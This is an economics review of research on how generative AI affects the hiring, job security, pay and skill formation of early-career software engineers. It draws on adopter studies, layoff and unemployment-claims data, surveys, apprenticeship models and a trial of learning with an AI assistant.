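*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) also found that firms that adopt generative AI employ fewer juniors. The study used LinkedIn résumés and job postings covering 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. It counted a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised at least one job for someone to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, making up 3.7% of the firms but about 16% of the employment in the data.

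Junior employment at adopters and other firms followed similar trends from 2015 to 2022. It then fell by about 9% at adopters, relative to other firms, within six quarters of the start of 2023. This was mainly due to slower hiring, as in the Copilot study. Senior employment kept growing. Tasks that AI can do also became less common in adopters' job advertisements for juniors but not in those for seniors, which supports the idea that AI replaced junior work.

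The main threat to this result is that firms choose when to hire AI specialists. A company that has decided to reorganise around a small senior team may advertise for one as part of the same plan. The advertisement would then predict the fall in junior jobs without AI having caused it. Similar trends before 2023 make this less likely but don't rule it out. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found no evidence that junior employment at adopting firms responds more strongly to changes in interest rates.

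*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) combined a survey with official records to study Danish workers and 7,000 workplaces. Early-career employment had declined in Denmark too, but according to Iscenko and Curto Millet's summary, comparing AI adopters with others showed that AI was not the cause, and that workplaces that adopted AI neither created nor cut more jobs than others. In the latest version of the study, the 2% limit on any average effect on earnings and hours also holds for whole workplaces.

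These official records are more reliable than LinkedIn profiles, which people choose when to update. But Danish workplaces, like American firms, chose whether to adopt AI. The study averages over eleven occupations, which could hide a 40% cut in the hiring of junior software engineers, especially as one year's hiring is small compared with total staff. It also measures the use of chatbots, whereas Copilot works inside engineers' code editors. The results are good evidence against a large early effect on exposed jobs in general, but they don't contradict a narrower effect on people hired mainly to write code.

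Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in a working paper published by Ramp Economics Lab, measure AI use by how much firms spend on it. Unlike a count of adopters, spending distinguishes a company with a few licences from one that runs agents all day. But the selection problem remains, because a firm with rising sales can afford both more AI and more staff.

Economy-wide statistics don't compare firms, so they avoid the problem of choosing a comparison group. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found no break in aggregate US employment trends after ChatGPT's release, in a 2025 analysis cited by Iscenko and Curto Millet. But young engineers are too small a part of the workforce for this result to show what happened to them.

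If employers everywhere stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to improve, firms that have adopted AI and firms that haven't will cut back together, and comparing them will show no effect, even if they are perfectly matched. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention this among the problems of adopter studies, along with poor measures of adoption and the effects that adopting firms have on their competitors.

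### Does AI do the work, or do managers expect it to?

Junior employment at the AI-adopting firms in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study began to fall in early 2023, before most companies could have reorganised their work around AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers were planning ahead, since a firm that expects to need fewer juniors in two years has a reason to stop recruiting them now, particularly if dismissing them later would be expensive. Companies began to mention AI more often in calls with investors in late 2022, and some prominent ones publicly linked hiring decisions to it in early 2023. But the researchers couldn't test this explanation with their data.

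An experiment that Frank and colleagues cite casts some doubt on the idea that AI caused the fall in junior hiring. Employers who saw evidence of what AI can do raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate, but they didn't change their hiring plans. They expected higher productivity, new kinds of jobs and more spending on training.

The contract dates can partly separate the effect of having AI tools from that of general expectations about AI. Managers at firms with early and late reviews read the same news about AI, so those expectations should have affected both groups equally. But hiring fell first at the firms that had reached a review, and it fell gradually as they rolled out licences, which suggests that having the tool mattered in itself. Buying it may also have changed what managers believed, though, and Raymond and Dillon can't tell whether a firm needed fewer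 juniors or only thought it would.

If engineers with AI really do the work that juniors used to do, better agents will probably reduce junior hiring further. But Hosseini and Lichtinger point out that the decline may be temporary if managers overestimated the early tools.

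## Are early-career engineers who already have jobs less secure?

There is little sign that AI has made employed juniors much more likely to lose their jobs. But because firms now hire fewer beginners, a junior who is laid off will probably take longer to find another job. Juniors who keep their jobs have less chance of moving somewhere better or negotiating a raise. The evidence here is thinner than the evidence on hiring, because almost no layoff data separate juniors from seniors.

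### What a lost job costs

In a low-hire, low-fire market, a lost job is harder to replace, even if dismissals stay rare. Engineers who see few vacancies also stay in their jobs, which makes openings even scarcer.

Suppose a junior engineer has a 5% chance of losing her job in any year. Her expected time out of work is that chance multiplied by the average length of a job search.

| Average search | Expected time out of work per year |
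|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 months, or about 6 days |
| 8 months | 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 months, or about 12 days |

When hiring slows, job searches take longer. An applicant with a 25% chance of getting a job each month needs four months on average (1 ÷ 0.25), and one with a 12.5% chance needs eight. If an engineer's expected search doubles in this way, so does the time she can expect to lose to unemployment, even though her employer is no more likely to dismiss her.

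When a laid-off junior engineer takes twice as long to find a job, her loss of income can more than double, because unemployment benefits run out. California pays up to half of previous earnings, capped at $450 a week, for at most 26 weeks (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026, *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*). A junior on $120,000 a year who is out of work for four months loses $40,000 in salary and receives about $7,800 in benefits, a net loss of about $32,000. After eight months, she has lost $80,000 and received $11,700, a net loss of about $68,000. Some juniors get nothing because they haven't worked long enough to qualify.

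### Layoffs in 2026

US technology companies announced 178,450 job cuts from January to November 2026, 16% more than in the same months of 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. Cuts across all industries fell by 41% to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026), but more than half of that fall came from government, which had cut very heavily in 2025. TrueUp, a website that tracks technology layoffs, puts the 2026 total at more than 200,000 people (KQED, *AI Is Making Tech Workers ‘Anxious and Overworked,’ New Report Says*, 2026).

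Employers named AI as a reason for 142,393 of the job cuts Challenger counted, or about 21%. That is 2.6 times as many as a year earlier, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The share is probably higher in technology, because mainly technology companies blamed AI until November.

The number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI varies too much from month to month to measure what AI can do. It was 38,579 in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. AI did not become less capable between May and October, so the count probably depends on when a few large companies announce cuts and how they explain them. Insurers and makers of consumer goods drove much of November's increase. One of these companies, Procter & Gamble, was describing plans for its supply staff up to 2030.

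### Why an employer might blame AI

A company that says AI has made it more efficient sounds better to investors than one that admits to weak sales or too much hiring. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that more than half of the IT companies in the Russell 3000 (a broad US share index) that reported third-quarter results mentioned AI and labour together on calls with investors. Mentioning the two together doesn't prove that any of them gave a false reason for a layoff. Some employers may even avoid naming AI because it would anger their staff.

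Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour data firm Lightcast, sees no sign in the data that AI is replacing workers on a large scale. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) adds that a plan that doesn't specify which work AI will change looks much like cost-cutting. This is a reasonable test for software companies, because a firm whose agents have really replaced junior engineers should be able to say which tickets the agents now handle and how many people used to handle them.

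An employer may also cut jobs to pay for AI. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, argued in April that money for jobs is going to AI whether or not AI does the work. For example, a hypothetical firm spends $100 million a year on 400 engineers, at $250,000 each, and then buys AI tools that cost $25,000 per engineer. On the same budget, it could afford only about 364 engineers ($100 million ÷ $275,000), so about 36 people would lose their jobs even if AI did none of their work.

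This pressure is greatest at companies that build data centres. Lichtenberg reports that companies worldwide will invest more than $1 trillion in AI in 2026. But budget cuts of this kind don't particularly threaten juniors, because they cost less than seniors and laying them off saves the firm less.

Counts of announced layoffs also leave out much of the reduction in jobs. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Lichtenberg points out that this total excludes hiring freezes and teams that shrink when companies don't replace people who leave.

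### Unemployment claims in California

Unemployment benefit claims don't depend on what employers say about AI. Hyman and colleagues worked with California's employment department to sort claims by the AI exposure of each claimant's last occupation. The most exposed quarter includes software developers and customer service representatives.

The researchers found no statewide surge in claims from exposed jobs up to May 2026. These jobs accounted for 27.8% of claims in 2017–19 and 30.3% in 2023–25, an increase that was not statistically significant. In more recent figures from the California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), claims from exposed jobs fell slightly in October, to about 49,800 a month.

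Graduates fared worse. In highly exposed jobs, claims from people with a bachelor's degree rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023. By May 2026 they had fallen to about 16,000, still 23% above the November 2022 level. Claims from exposed jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area also rose by more than half and stayed high.

The jump in 2023 came too early for AI to be a likely main cause, and Hyman and colleagues think it probably reflects the aftermath of the pandemic. They find it harder to explain without AI why claims were still high in 2025 and 2026. But they count total claims rather than claims per worker, so the total could rise if more graduates now work in exposed jobs, even if each graduate's job is as secure as before. The result is therefore suggestive evidence that AI has led to some layoffs among graduates, and the researchers call it descriptive.

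The researchers also tested whether AI-related layoffs would show up in the claims data at all. They chose six large employers that had announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs, and took the layoff dates, between March 2024 and April 2025, from the notices that US law requires. Claims from these employers' staff had been about 100 a week and rose sharply in the week of the layoffs, especially among people in exposed jobs. An estimated 58% of the affected staff claimed within ten weeks. The test shows that such layoffs are visible in the data, but it can't confirm that AI caused them, because the researchers relied partly on the companies' own explanations when choosing the six.

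Claims for unemployment benefits by young people from AI-exposed jobs did not rise unusually. This is weak evidence that juniors are safe, since young people claim less often and many don't qualify. Lichtenberg reports that unemployment among young US tech workers has risen and is now higher than among tech workers as a whole, but that rate includes both juniors who lost a job and graduates who never found one.

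### Can dismissals rise while departures stay flat?

The payroll study and the Copilot study found no rise in separations that could explain the fall in junior employment. However, separations include resignations, which usually become rarer when there are few jobs to move to. Dismissals can therefore increase without any increase in the total, as in this invented firm with 100 engineers:

| | Resign in a year | Lose their jobs | Total leaving |
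|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 15 | 3 | 18 |
| After | 8 | 6 | 14 |

An engineer's risk of dismissal could double even while fewer people leave the firm overall. This could reconcile the payroll records with the rise in claims among Californian graduates. Researchers would need records of both the reason for each departure and the person's level to find out whether this has happened to juniors.

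### AI use as a condition of the job

Engineers can also lose their jobs for not using AI, as some did at Coinbase, but there seem to be no figures on how often this happens. Many respondents to the Harness survey feared that employers would use data on AI in performance evaluations, and there seem to be no figures on how many employers do this either.

Amazon employees gamed an internal leaderboard of AI use, according to *Human Resources Director*. If managers use AI-use figures in reviews, a junior engineer who hands every ticket to an agent will score better than one who uses AI only where it helps.

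Some workers resist AI tools because they fear for their jobs. *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) describes a survey by Writer, which sells AI agents, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence. The survey found that a significant share of employees were trying to sabotage their company's AI plans, and some admitted to tampering with performance reviews to make AI look less effective. Employees who do this at a company that requires AI use could lose their jobs.

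### Getting stuck

Technology workers have become less willing to look for another job when their employer cuts staff. In a survey by the job site Indeed, 41% said they would consider looking elsewhere if their company had layoffs that didn't affect them directly, down from 70% a year earlier, according to Briefly's *AI fear might not be the only reason*. Lower anxiety may partly explain this, since the share worried about layoffs at their company also fell, from 39% to 31%. But willingness to look fell much further than worry did, which suggests that many saw few jobs worth moving to.

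The technology recruitment site Dice (2026) lists people with five to nine and 15 to 19 years of experience among the groups most likely to leave their employers, but not those in their first few years. Juniors may have fewer offers, or they may want to stay long enough to learn the job.

A junior who can't move also can't credibly threaten to leave if her team stops giving her work that would prepare her for promotion.

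### Pay and promotion

Juniors with jobs don't seem to have lost base pay because of AI so far, judging by the US payroll records and the Danish study described earlier. Employers could still be cutting bonuses or shares, which the US records leave out. No study seems to have measured whether juniors now wait longer for promotion.

Slow hiring could hold down pay over a longer period, because people often get their largest raises by changing employers. Suppose a junior engineer earns $100,000 and gets a 3% raise each year. After four years, she earns about $112,600. If one of those raises had been a 15% raise from changing jobs, she would earn about $125,700, roughly $13,000 a year more. *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026) gives US inflation as 3.8% in October. At that rate, a 3% raise doesn't keep up with prices.

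An early-career engineer earns less for each piece of work if her employer expects more work for the same salary. If her output rises by a quarter, her pay per unit of output falls by 20%.

### How secure workers feel

The most alarming recent survey is from Tech Equity, an Oakland research and advocacy nonprofit, which surveyed 373 employed and unemployed US tech workers. KQED reports that 78% said AI had increased stress at work, and 76% of those with jobs were concerned about its impact on job security.

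These percentages probably overstate how worried tech workers are in general. Respondents chose to take part, and What We Will, the worker-led group that ran the survey with Tech Equity, told them the results could support "pro-labor legislative campaigns". The group formed in response to mass layoffs, so people who had lost jobs or expected to were more likely to hear about the survey and answer it. Respondents could also be concerned about AI's impact on job security without expecting to lose their own jobs.

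A larger survey found much less fear of AI itself. Segal and Rachitsky (2026) asked tech workers about their jobs in *How tech workers are feeling in 2026*, a survey for a newsletter on products and careers. About 6,000 people answered, according to ZDNET's *The top AI fear for 6000 tech pros isn't losing their jobs* (2026). They weren't a random sample either, but Segal and Rachitsky asked them separately about losing a job and about losing it to AI.

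| Survey | Worry | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tech Equity | AI's impact on job security (employed respondents) | 76% |
| Segal and Rachitsky | Losing their job | about 40% |
| Segal and Rachitsky | Losing their job to AI | 22% |
| Segal and Rachitsky | More work for the same pay | 51% |
| Indeed | Layoffs at their company | 31% |
| Indeed | AI taking over their role | 35% |

Segal and Rachitsky also asked how AI had changed people's view of themselves as professionals. Nearly half felt able to do more and better work, while 19% felt either less sure of where they stood or less valuable. People's answers predicted their career optimism better than role, level and company size combined. Seniority therefore seems to affect how people feel less than their experience with AI does, although people who are generally pessimistic may answer both questions negatively.

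Fear of losing a job can change even when a person's own risk doesn't. One executive coach told Fortune (2026) that her clients' worries spike when big companies announce layoffs. In late summer 2025, the payroll company ADP surveyed workers around the world and found widespread job insecurity, even though global unemployment had been historically low for three years (Fortune, 2026).

### Who is most at risk?

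The available data point to graduates in AI-exposed jobs and to the San Francisco Bay Area, but they don't show that junior engineers there lose their jobs more often than senior ones. In Segal and Rachitsky's survey, designers and researchers feared losing their jobs most, so engineers may not be the most anxious group in technology.

Layoff news can also mislead about a whole country's job market. The Israel Innovation Authority's *High-Tech Employment Survey* (2026) describes a wave of reports about layoffs and closures at Israeli technology companies, but official statistics for February 2026 showed about 15,000 vacancies and rising employment in the sector.

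Engineers in poorer countries may have more to lose. *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires* (Srinivasa Desikan, 2026) describes the work of junior developers and maintainers as the easiest to hand to an agent, and attributes the role of offshore engineers in cities such as Bangalore to demand for cheap code. If agents make code even cheaper, an engineer in India could lose work because a client in California cancels a contract. That loss wouldn't appear in California's unemployment claims and might not appear in a count of US layoffs.

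Srinivasa Desikan bases the essay on engineers' writing, conversations with former colleagues, and more than four million posts and comments on Hacker News and Reddit. These sources show how engineers describe their work but don't measure job losses. Raymond and Dillon's figures for India are too imprecise to settle the question, and they cover hiring rather than layoffs.

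## If AI does the beginner's tasks, how do juniors become senior?

Juniors can still learn with AI if they use it to understand a problem, but they seem to learn much less if they let it do the work. In an Anthropic trial, programmers with an AI assistant scored 50% on a test of what they had just worked on, compared with 67% for those without one. Firms may also have less reason to train beginners, because AI is best at the simple work that used to help pay for training.

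This doesn't prove that engineers as a group are becoming less skilled. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) points out that records of AI use show what people do with it but not what they could do alone. Experiments do test what people can do alone, but in narrower groups and settings.

### Who pays for a junior's training?

A firm usually loses money on a junior at first and recovers it later if she stays. Meanwhile, she learns by working through small tickets, and that work covers part of the cost of training her.

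The economist Gary Becker pointed out that if a firm teaches skills that are useful anywhere, a rival can hire the worker as soon as she has them. In *The AI Becker problem*, an essay in Silicon Continent, the economist Luis Garicano argues that firms used to tolerate this risk because juniors did valuable work while they learned. A law firm, for example, can charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. If AI does that work, the firm has to pay for the training some other way.

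The invented figures below, in thousands of dollars, show how this could affect a software firm. The first year costs $100,000 in salary and $40,000 in senior engineers' time. "Value" means what the junior adds to what her colleagues and their tools would produce without her.

| Year | Cost | Value before AI | Value with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 100 | 40 |
| 2 | 130 | 130 | 90 |
| 3 | 130 | 170 | 170 |
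| 4 | 140 | 200 | 220 |
| 5 | 140 | 200 | 220 |
| Total gain over five years | | 120 | 60 |

AI lowers a junior engineer's value to the firm in her first two years, when an agent could do most of her tickets, and raises it once she is experienced. If she stays for five years, she is still worth hiring. But if she leaves after two, the firm loses $140,000, compared with $40,000 before AI. To break even on average, the firm now needs a 70% chance that she will stay for all five years, up from 25% before AI.

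The industry would still gain from training her, because from the third year on she produces more than she costs, whoever employs her. But a rival has no training costs to recover, so it can offer her a raise. Her first employer must then match the offer and give up some of its later gain, or lose her. It would solve the problem if she paid for her own training through a lower salary, but in this example that would mean working the whole first year for nothing.

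There is some evidence that firms are right to worry about poaching. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) cites Emanuel and colleagues' study of engineers at a Fortune 500 company. Younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code, but they were also more likely to be poached for better jobs.

Some firms already hire only engineers trained elsewhere. In a report that Silicon Continent quotes, a technology executive said his company no longer hired software engineers below a level that usually requires three to seven years of experience.

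### How long an apprenticeship lasts

In *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (2013), Garicano and Rayo ask how an expert can profit from training a novice who has no money and can leave at any time. The novice's knowledge, *X*, runs from 0 to 1, and her yearly output is *f*(*X*). She gives the expert all her output during training, then keeps *f*(1) a year once she knows everything. A dollar next year is worth *δ* dollars today, where *δ* < 1.

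If she leaves early, she can start keeping her output at once, but it stays at its current level. With *n* years of training left, she is willing to stay only if

***f*(*X*) ≤ *δ*^*n* × *f*(1)**

Suppose *δ* is 0.85. If she produces more than 61% of full output (0.85³) three years before her training ends, she would do better to leave. The expert wants her to be as productive as possible without leaving, so he teaches her just enough to reach each year's limit. Her output then grows by about 18% a year (1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.18).

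A longer apprenticeship gives the expert more years of her output, but she has to start at a lower level. His total return in today's money is

***n* × *δ*^*n* × *f*(1)**

With *δ* at 0.85, this is highest when *n* is 6, and the novice starts at 38% of full output. For any *δ*, the best starting point is close to 1/*e* (*e* is about 2.718), or 37%. Garicano and Rayo (2017) call this the "1/*e* rule" in the published version of the paper. The expert could teach everything at once, so the delay is pure waste for society. He spreads the training out only because the novice would otherwise leave without paying.

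Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model AI as a technology that does the simplest work by itself. In their model, a novice is useful only if she knows enough to outperform the AI. The effect on training depends on *R*, the ratio of a fully trained person's output to that of a novice who can just outperform the AI. If *R* is above *e*, training is at least as profitable as before AI. If *R* is below *e*, apprenticeships get shorter, and further advances in AI could end them.

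The earlier formula gives a rough idea of why. If *R* is 4, a novice outperforms the AI once she reaches 25% of full output, so the expert can still start her at 37% as before. If *R* is 2, she must start at 50%, which leaves the expert only a little over four years of training to sell. His return falls slightly, from 2.3 to 2.1 times a trained person's yearly output. If *R* is 1.25, she must start at 80% and needs less than a year and a half of training, and his return falls to 1.1. If recruiting her and bringing her up to the starting level takes 1.5 years' worth of output, the expert would train her when *R* is 4 or 2, but not when it is 1.25.

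AI can also raise *R* by making experts more productive. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Luis Rayo describes this as a race between a rising floor and a rising ceiling. To see which is winning, a software firm would have to compare what its experienced engineers produce with AI to what AI produces alone.

Kent Beck argues that juniors are a better bet because AI helps them learn faster. In the model, however, a junior who learns faster also runs out of things to learn from her employer sooner, and then has less reason to stay. The model probably exaggerates this risk for software firms, because it assumes that all knowledge is equally useful at other employers. An engineer who knows one company's payment system well is worth more to that company than to a rival.

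### Who learns from whom

Juniors could learn less even if firms hired as many of them as before. In Ide's model, people work first as novices and then as experts, and each novice ends up exactly as skilled as the expert she worked for. An expert with skill *q* needs *N* routine tasks done. Machines do *I* of them with productivity *m*, and novices do the rest with a lower productivity *h*:

**output = *q* × *m*^*I* × *h*^(*N* − *I*)**

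Each expert who produces anything therefore employs *N* − *I* novices. The best experts pass their skill to several people, while the weakest get no novices and their skills die out, so the average rises from one generation to the next. In the long run, output per generation grows by a factor of

**(*N* − *I*)^*θ***

where *θ* is higher if exceptionally skilled people are less rare. With the values Ide uses for an illustration (*N* = 2.7, *I* = 1, *θ* = 0.5), output grows by 30% per generation. If machines take over slightly more of the work, so that *I* rises to 1.2, growth falls to 22%.

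Output jumps at first when machines are introduced, because they are better at the routine tasks. But the best experts then take on fewer novices. The remaining novices still find jobs, because their labour allows less skilled experts to start producing, but they learn from worse teachers. A novice would pay to stay with a top expert, but she has no savings, can't borrow against her future skill, and can't accept a wage below zero.

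The effect reverses if AI saves experts so much supervision time that they can run more projects and take on more novices in total. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better, but says there is little direct evidence on where displaced juniors go. The model also assumes that novices learn only from the expert they work for. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that workers learn from the tasks they perform. In that case, a junior could lose useful practice to AI even if she kept the same mentor.

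### A trial of learning with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how well programmers learn something new with AI. They recruited 52 people through an online work platform and paid each $150. All had programmed in Python for more than a year, but none had used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. A randomly chosen half got a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a complete solution.

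Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, then took a 14-question quiz without AI. The quiz covered finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts.

The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the group without AI in about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second program, while everyone with AI finished it. Some people with AI saved little time because they spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

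The AI group did clearly worse on the quiz (p = 0.01). Anthropic reports that it scored 50%, compared with 67% for the group without AI. Anthropic calls this "17% lower", but the gap is 17 percentage points, which makes the score about a quarter lower in relative terms. The paper gives a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or 15.4 percentage points. The gap was largest on finding errors, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

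Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience and only four had three years or less. The AI group scored lower at every level of experience, so the result concerns learning an unfamiliar tool, not beginners in particular.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

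| What they did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
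| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, as good as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged 33%. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked good questions may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio. So although the trial shows that access to AI reduced learning on average, it doesn't show that a junior who changed how she used AI would learn as much as the people in the first three rows.

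The quiz also came right after the task, so nobody knows how large the gap would have been a month later. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm than the chat assistant in their study did, because an engineer can use an agent while thinking less about the problem.

Older evidence suggests that beginners can rely on AI too much. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, less experienced programmers there worked faster and wrote better code, according to a study of 36,000 GitHub users described in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). Experienced programmers became slightly slower at routine tasks. These results may reflect the quality of ChatGPT's code in 2023 more than any effect on learning, and current models make far fewer mistakes.

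A small loss of learning can matter more over a career than in a single afternoon. In a model from *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), people gain skill through effort and lose it over time, and AI reduces their effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, AI raises a skilled engineer's output from 10 to 11 and an unskilled one's from 5 to 6. If 75% of engineers are skilled without AI but only 50% are with it, average output falls from 8.75 to 8.5, even though AI makes engineers at each skill level more productive.

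### Learning against a deadline

Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as possible, so their trial can't show whether people learn more with AI when they have plenty of time. In the table, the people who just had AI write everything finished in 19.5 minutes, about a fifth less than the 24 minutes taken by those who then asked questions about the code. A junior's manager would see finished code sooner and would have no reason to notice that the junior had learned less.

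Anthropic warns that juniors under time pressure may hand tasks to AI in ways that harm their skills. Students in South Korea described doing this in interviews for Yu and Moon (2026), *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* One said he tried not to take shortcuts but was "so pressed for time that I end up doing it anyway". Another presented AI-generated material during an internship without understanding it, because she had no time to check it.

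A tight deadline can therefore make later deadlines harder to meet. If a junior hands a ticket to an AI agent to save an hour this week, she may need longer to check the agent's work on a similar ticket next month.

### When small tickets go to seniors

In March 2026, Yu and Moon interviewed six engineers with at least six years of experience and eight students or recent graduates who had not yet started their careers. The senior engineers said that AI let them do work they would once have given to beginners.

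A startup founder let many juniors go in the second half of 2025 and saw "no impact whatsoever" on productivity. He couldn't think of anything a junior does better than a 100,000-won (roughly $70) Claude subscription. But he had learned the trade himself as a part-time developer, fixing and testing whatever came up. He called the question of who will become the next senior a serious problem and said "nobody has a solution".

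One senior engineer at a large company disagreed. He said he could now do most of the juniors' old tasks himself, but that the juniors' work and what they learned from it had hardly changed. Yu and Moon suggest that large firms with formal training may protect beginners' work better than startups do, but this is only a guess based on one account.

The students mostly talked about university. One took two similar courses and got the same grade in both, but felt he had learned much more in the one where he didn't rely on ChatGPT. He started using it because his classmates were getting nearly perfect scores with it. Several students said they no longer learned what bad solutions look like. A senior engineer independently said that knowing how not to do the work is what makes someone senior.

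Yu and Moon recruited participants through their own networks and interviewed each person only once. None of the eight younger people had started a permanent engineering job, so the interviews can't show how employed juniors are developing. South Korea also has unusually high AI use at work and very little graduate recruitment. The interviews help show how beginners can lose practice, but we can't use them to estimate how many have.

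### The case that juniors will adapt

AI can tutor juniors at any time, for example by explaining a colleague's code line by line. The trial gives this some support, since people who asked about concepts did well. *AI and the Future of Talent* (Garicano, 2025) distinguishes AI that advises a person from AI that does the work alone. Advice can spread experts' knowledge to beginners, as it seems to have done in customer support, while AI that works alone tends to replace beginners. Firms have some choice between the two, but coding agents have moved software engineering towards AI that works alone.

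Juniors may also start on harder work. Rayo expects this if AI keeps increasing what trained people can do, and Marc Brooker of AWS wants new engineers to own projects early for a similar reason. At Microsoft, juniors already merge more pull requests with agents, which shows that they can deliver more but not that they could explain the code or repair it without the agent. One of the senior engineers in South Korea expected children who grow up building things with AI to reach a senior level before they start work, though he thought today's juniors were caught in between.

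Past changes in programming also support the optimists. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (Alenezi, 2026) describes how programmers moved from assembly language, which closely follows a processor's instructions, to languages that are easier to read, and later from running their own servers to renting capacity in the cloud. Each change removed routine work, but people still wrote and maintained code. Few engineers today can write assembly, and most never need to.

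Engineers could stop learning assembly because compilers, which translate their code for the processor, give predictable results. But an AI agent can return code that doesn't match the request, or different code each time, so someone still needs the skill to judge its work. If agents become as dependable as compilers, juniors will need less of that skill, and the loss of practice will matter less.

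A profession can also survive without staying open to beginners. Autor and Thompson (2025) find in *Expertise* that earlier automation of routine tasks reduced employment in the occupations that did a lot of them but often raised wages there. They argue that when machines take over an occupation's easier tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more. Software engineering could likewise end up with well-paid seniors and few ways for beginners to enter.

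### What employers plan and what might help

In LeadDev's *The AI Impact Report 2026* (2026), a survey of 591 engineering leaders, 62% expected firms to hire fewer beginners, and 31% measured productivity gains from AI. If everyone answered both questions, at least 31% of the leaders expected fewer junior hires but had not measured those gains. Their expectations for the industry may differ from their plans for their own teams, and some employers, such as IBM, say they are hiring more juniors.

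Employers can reserve some tasks for beginners so that they still get practice. One senior engineer described her team's approach to Yu and Moon. Newcomers first find something tiny, such as a missing full stop, and take the correction through review and release. They then get larger tasks, which they have to define themselves. Colleagues are available for questions but don't tell them how to solve the tasks. Finally, the team asks them to find a problem and try to solve it. Yu and Moon report no measurements of how well this works.

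The evidence is better for time with experienced colleagues. Emanuel and colleagues used office closures and a later return to the office to compare engineers who sat near senior colleagues with those who didn't. This makes the gains in code quality they found less likely to reflect which juniors chose to come in. Regular paired review, in which a junior and a senior go through a change together, might have some of the same benefit, but it would take up senior engineers' time, which is already scarce at firms where AI has increased the amount of code to check.

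AI tools such as Claude Code and ChatGPT offer learning modes meant to build understanding. Juniors have to choose to use them, which is hardest when a deadline is close.

Yu and Moon propose that universities require courses in which AI can't do the learning for the student. They point to other professions that protect skills from automation. US regulators urge airlines to let pilots fly by hand, and require nuclear plant operators to train regularly in simulators. But those measures mainly keep trained people in practice, and junior engineers still have to learn the skills. Rayo would have universities teach more general principles, so that graduates can do more than AI alone from their first day at work.

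A rival can still hire the junior once she has learned. Firms could ask trainees to accept lower pay for some years after training, but then the trainees bear the cost. Competitors could also share training costs through an industry scheme, or the government could subsidise training. Silicon Continent cites Singapore's SkillsFuture programme, which refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training.

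In the invented example, with a $60,000 first-year subsidy, the firm would need only a 40% chance that the junior stays, down from 70%. That could persuade the firm to hire a junior again, although the government would also pay for some juniors whom firms would have hired anyway.
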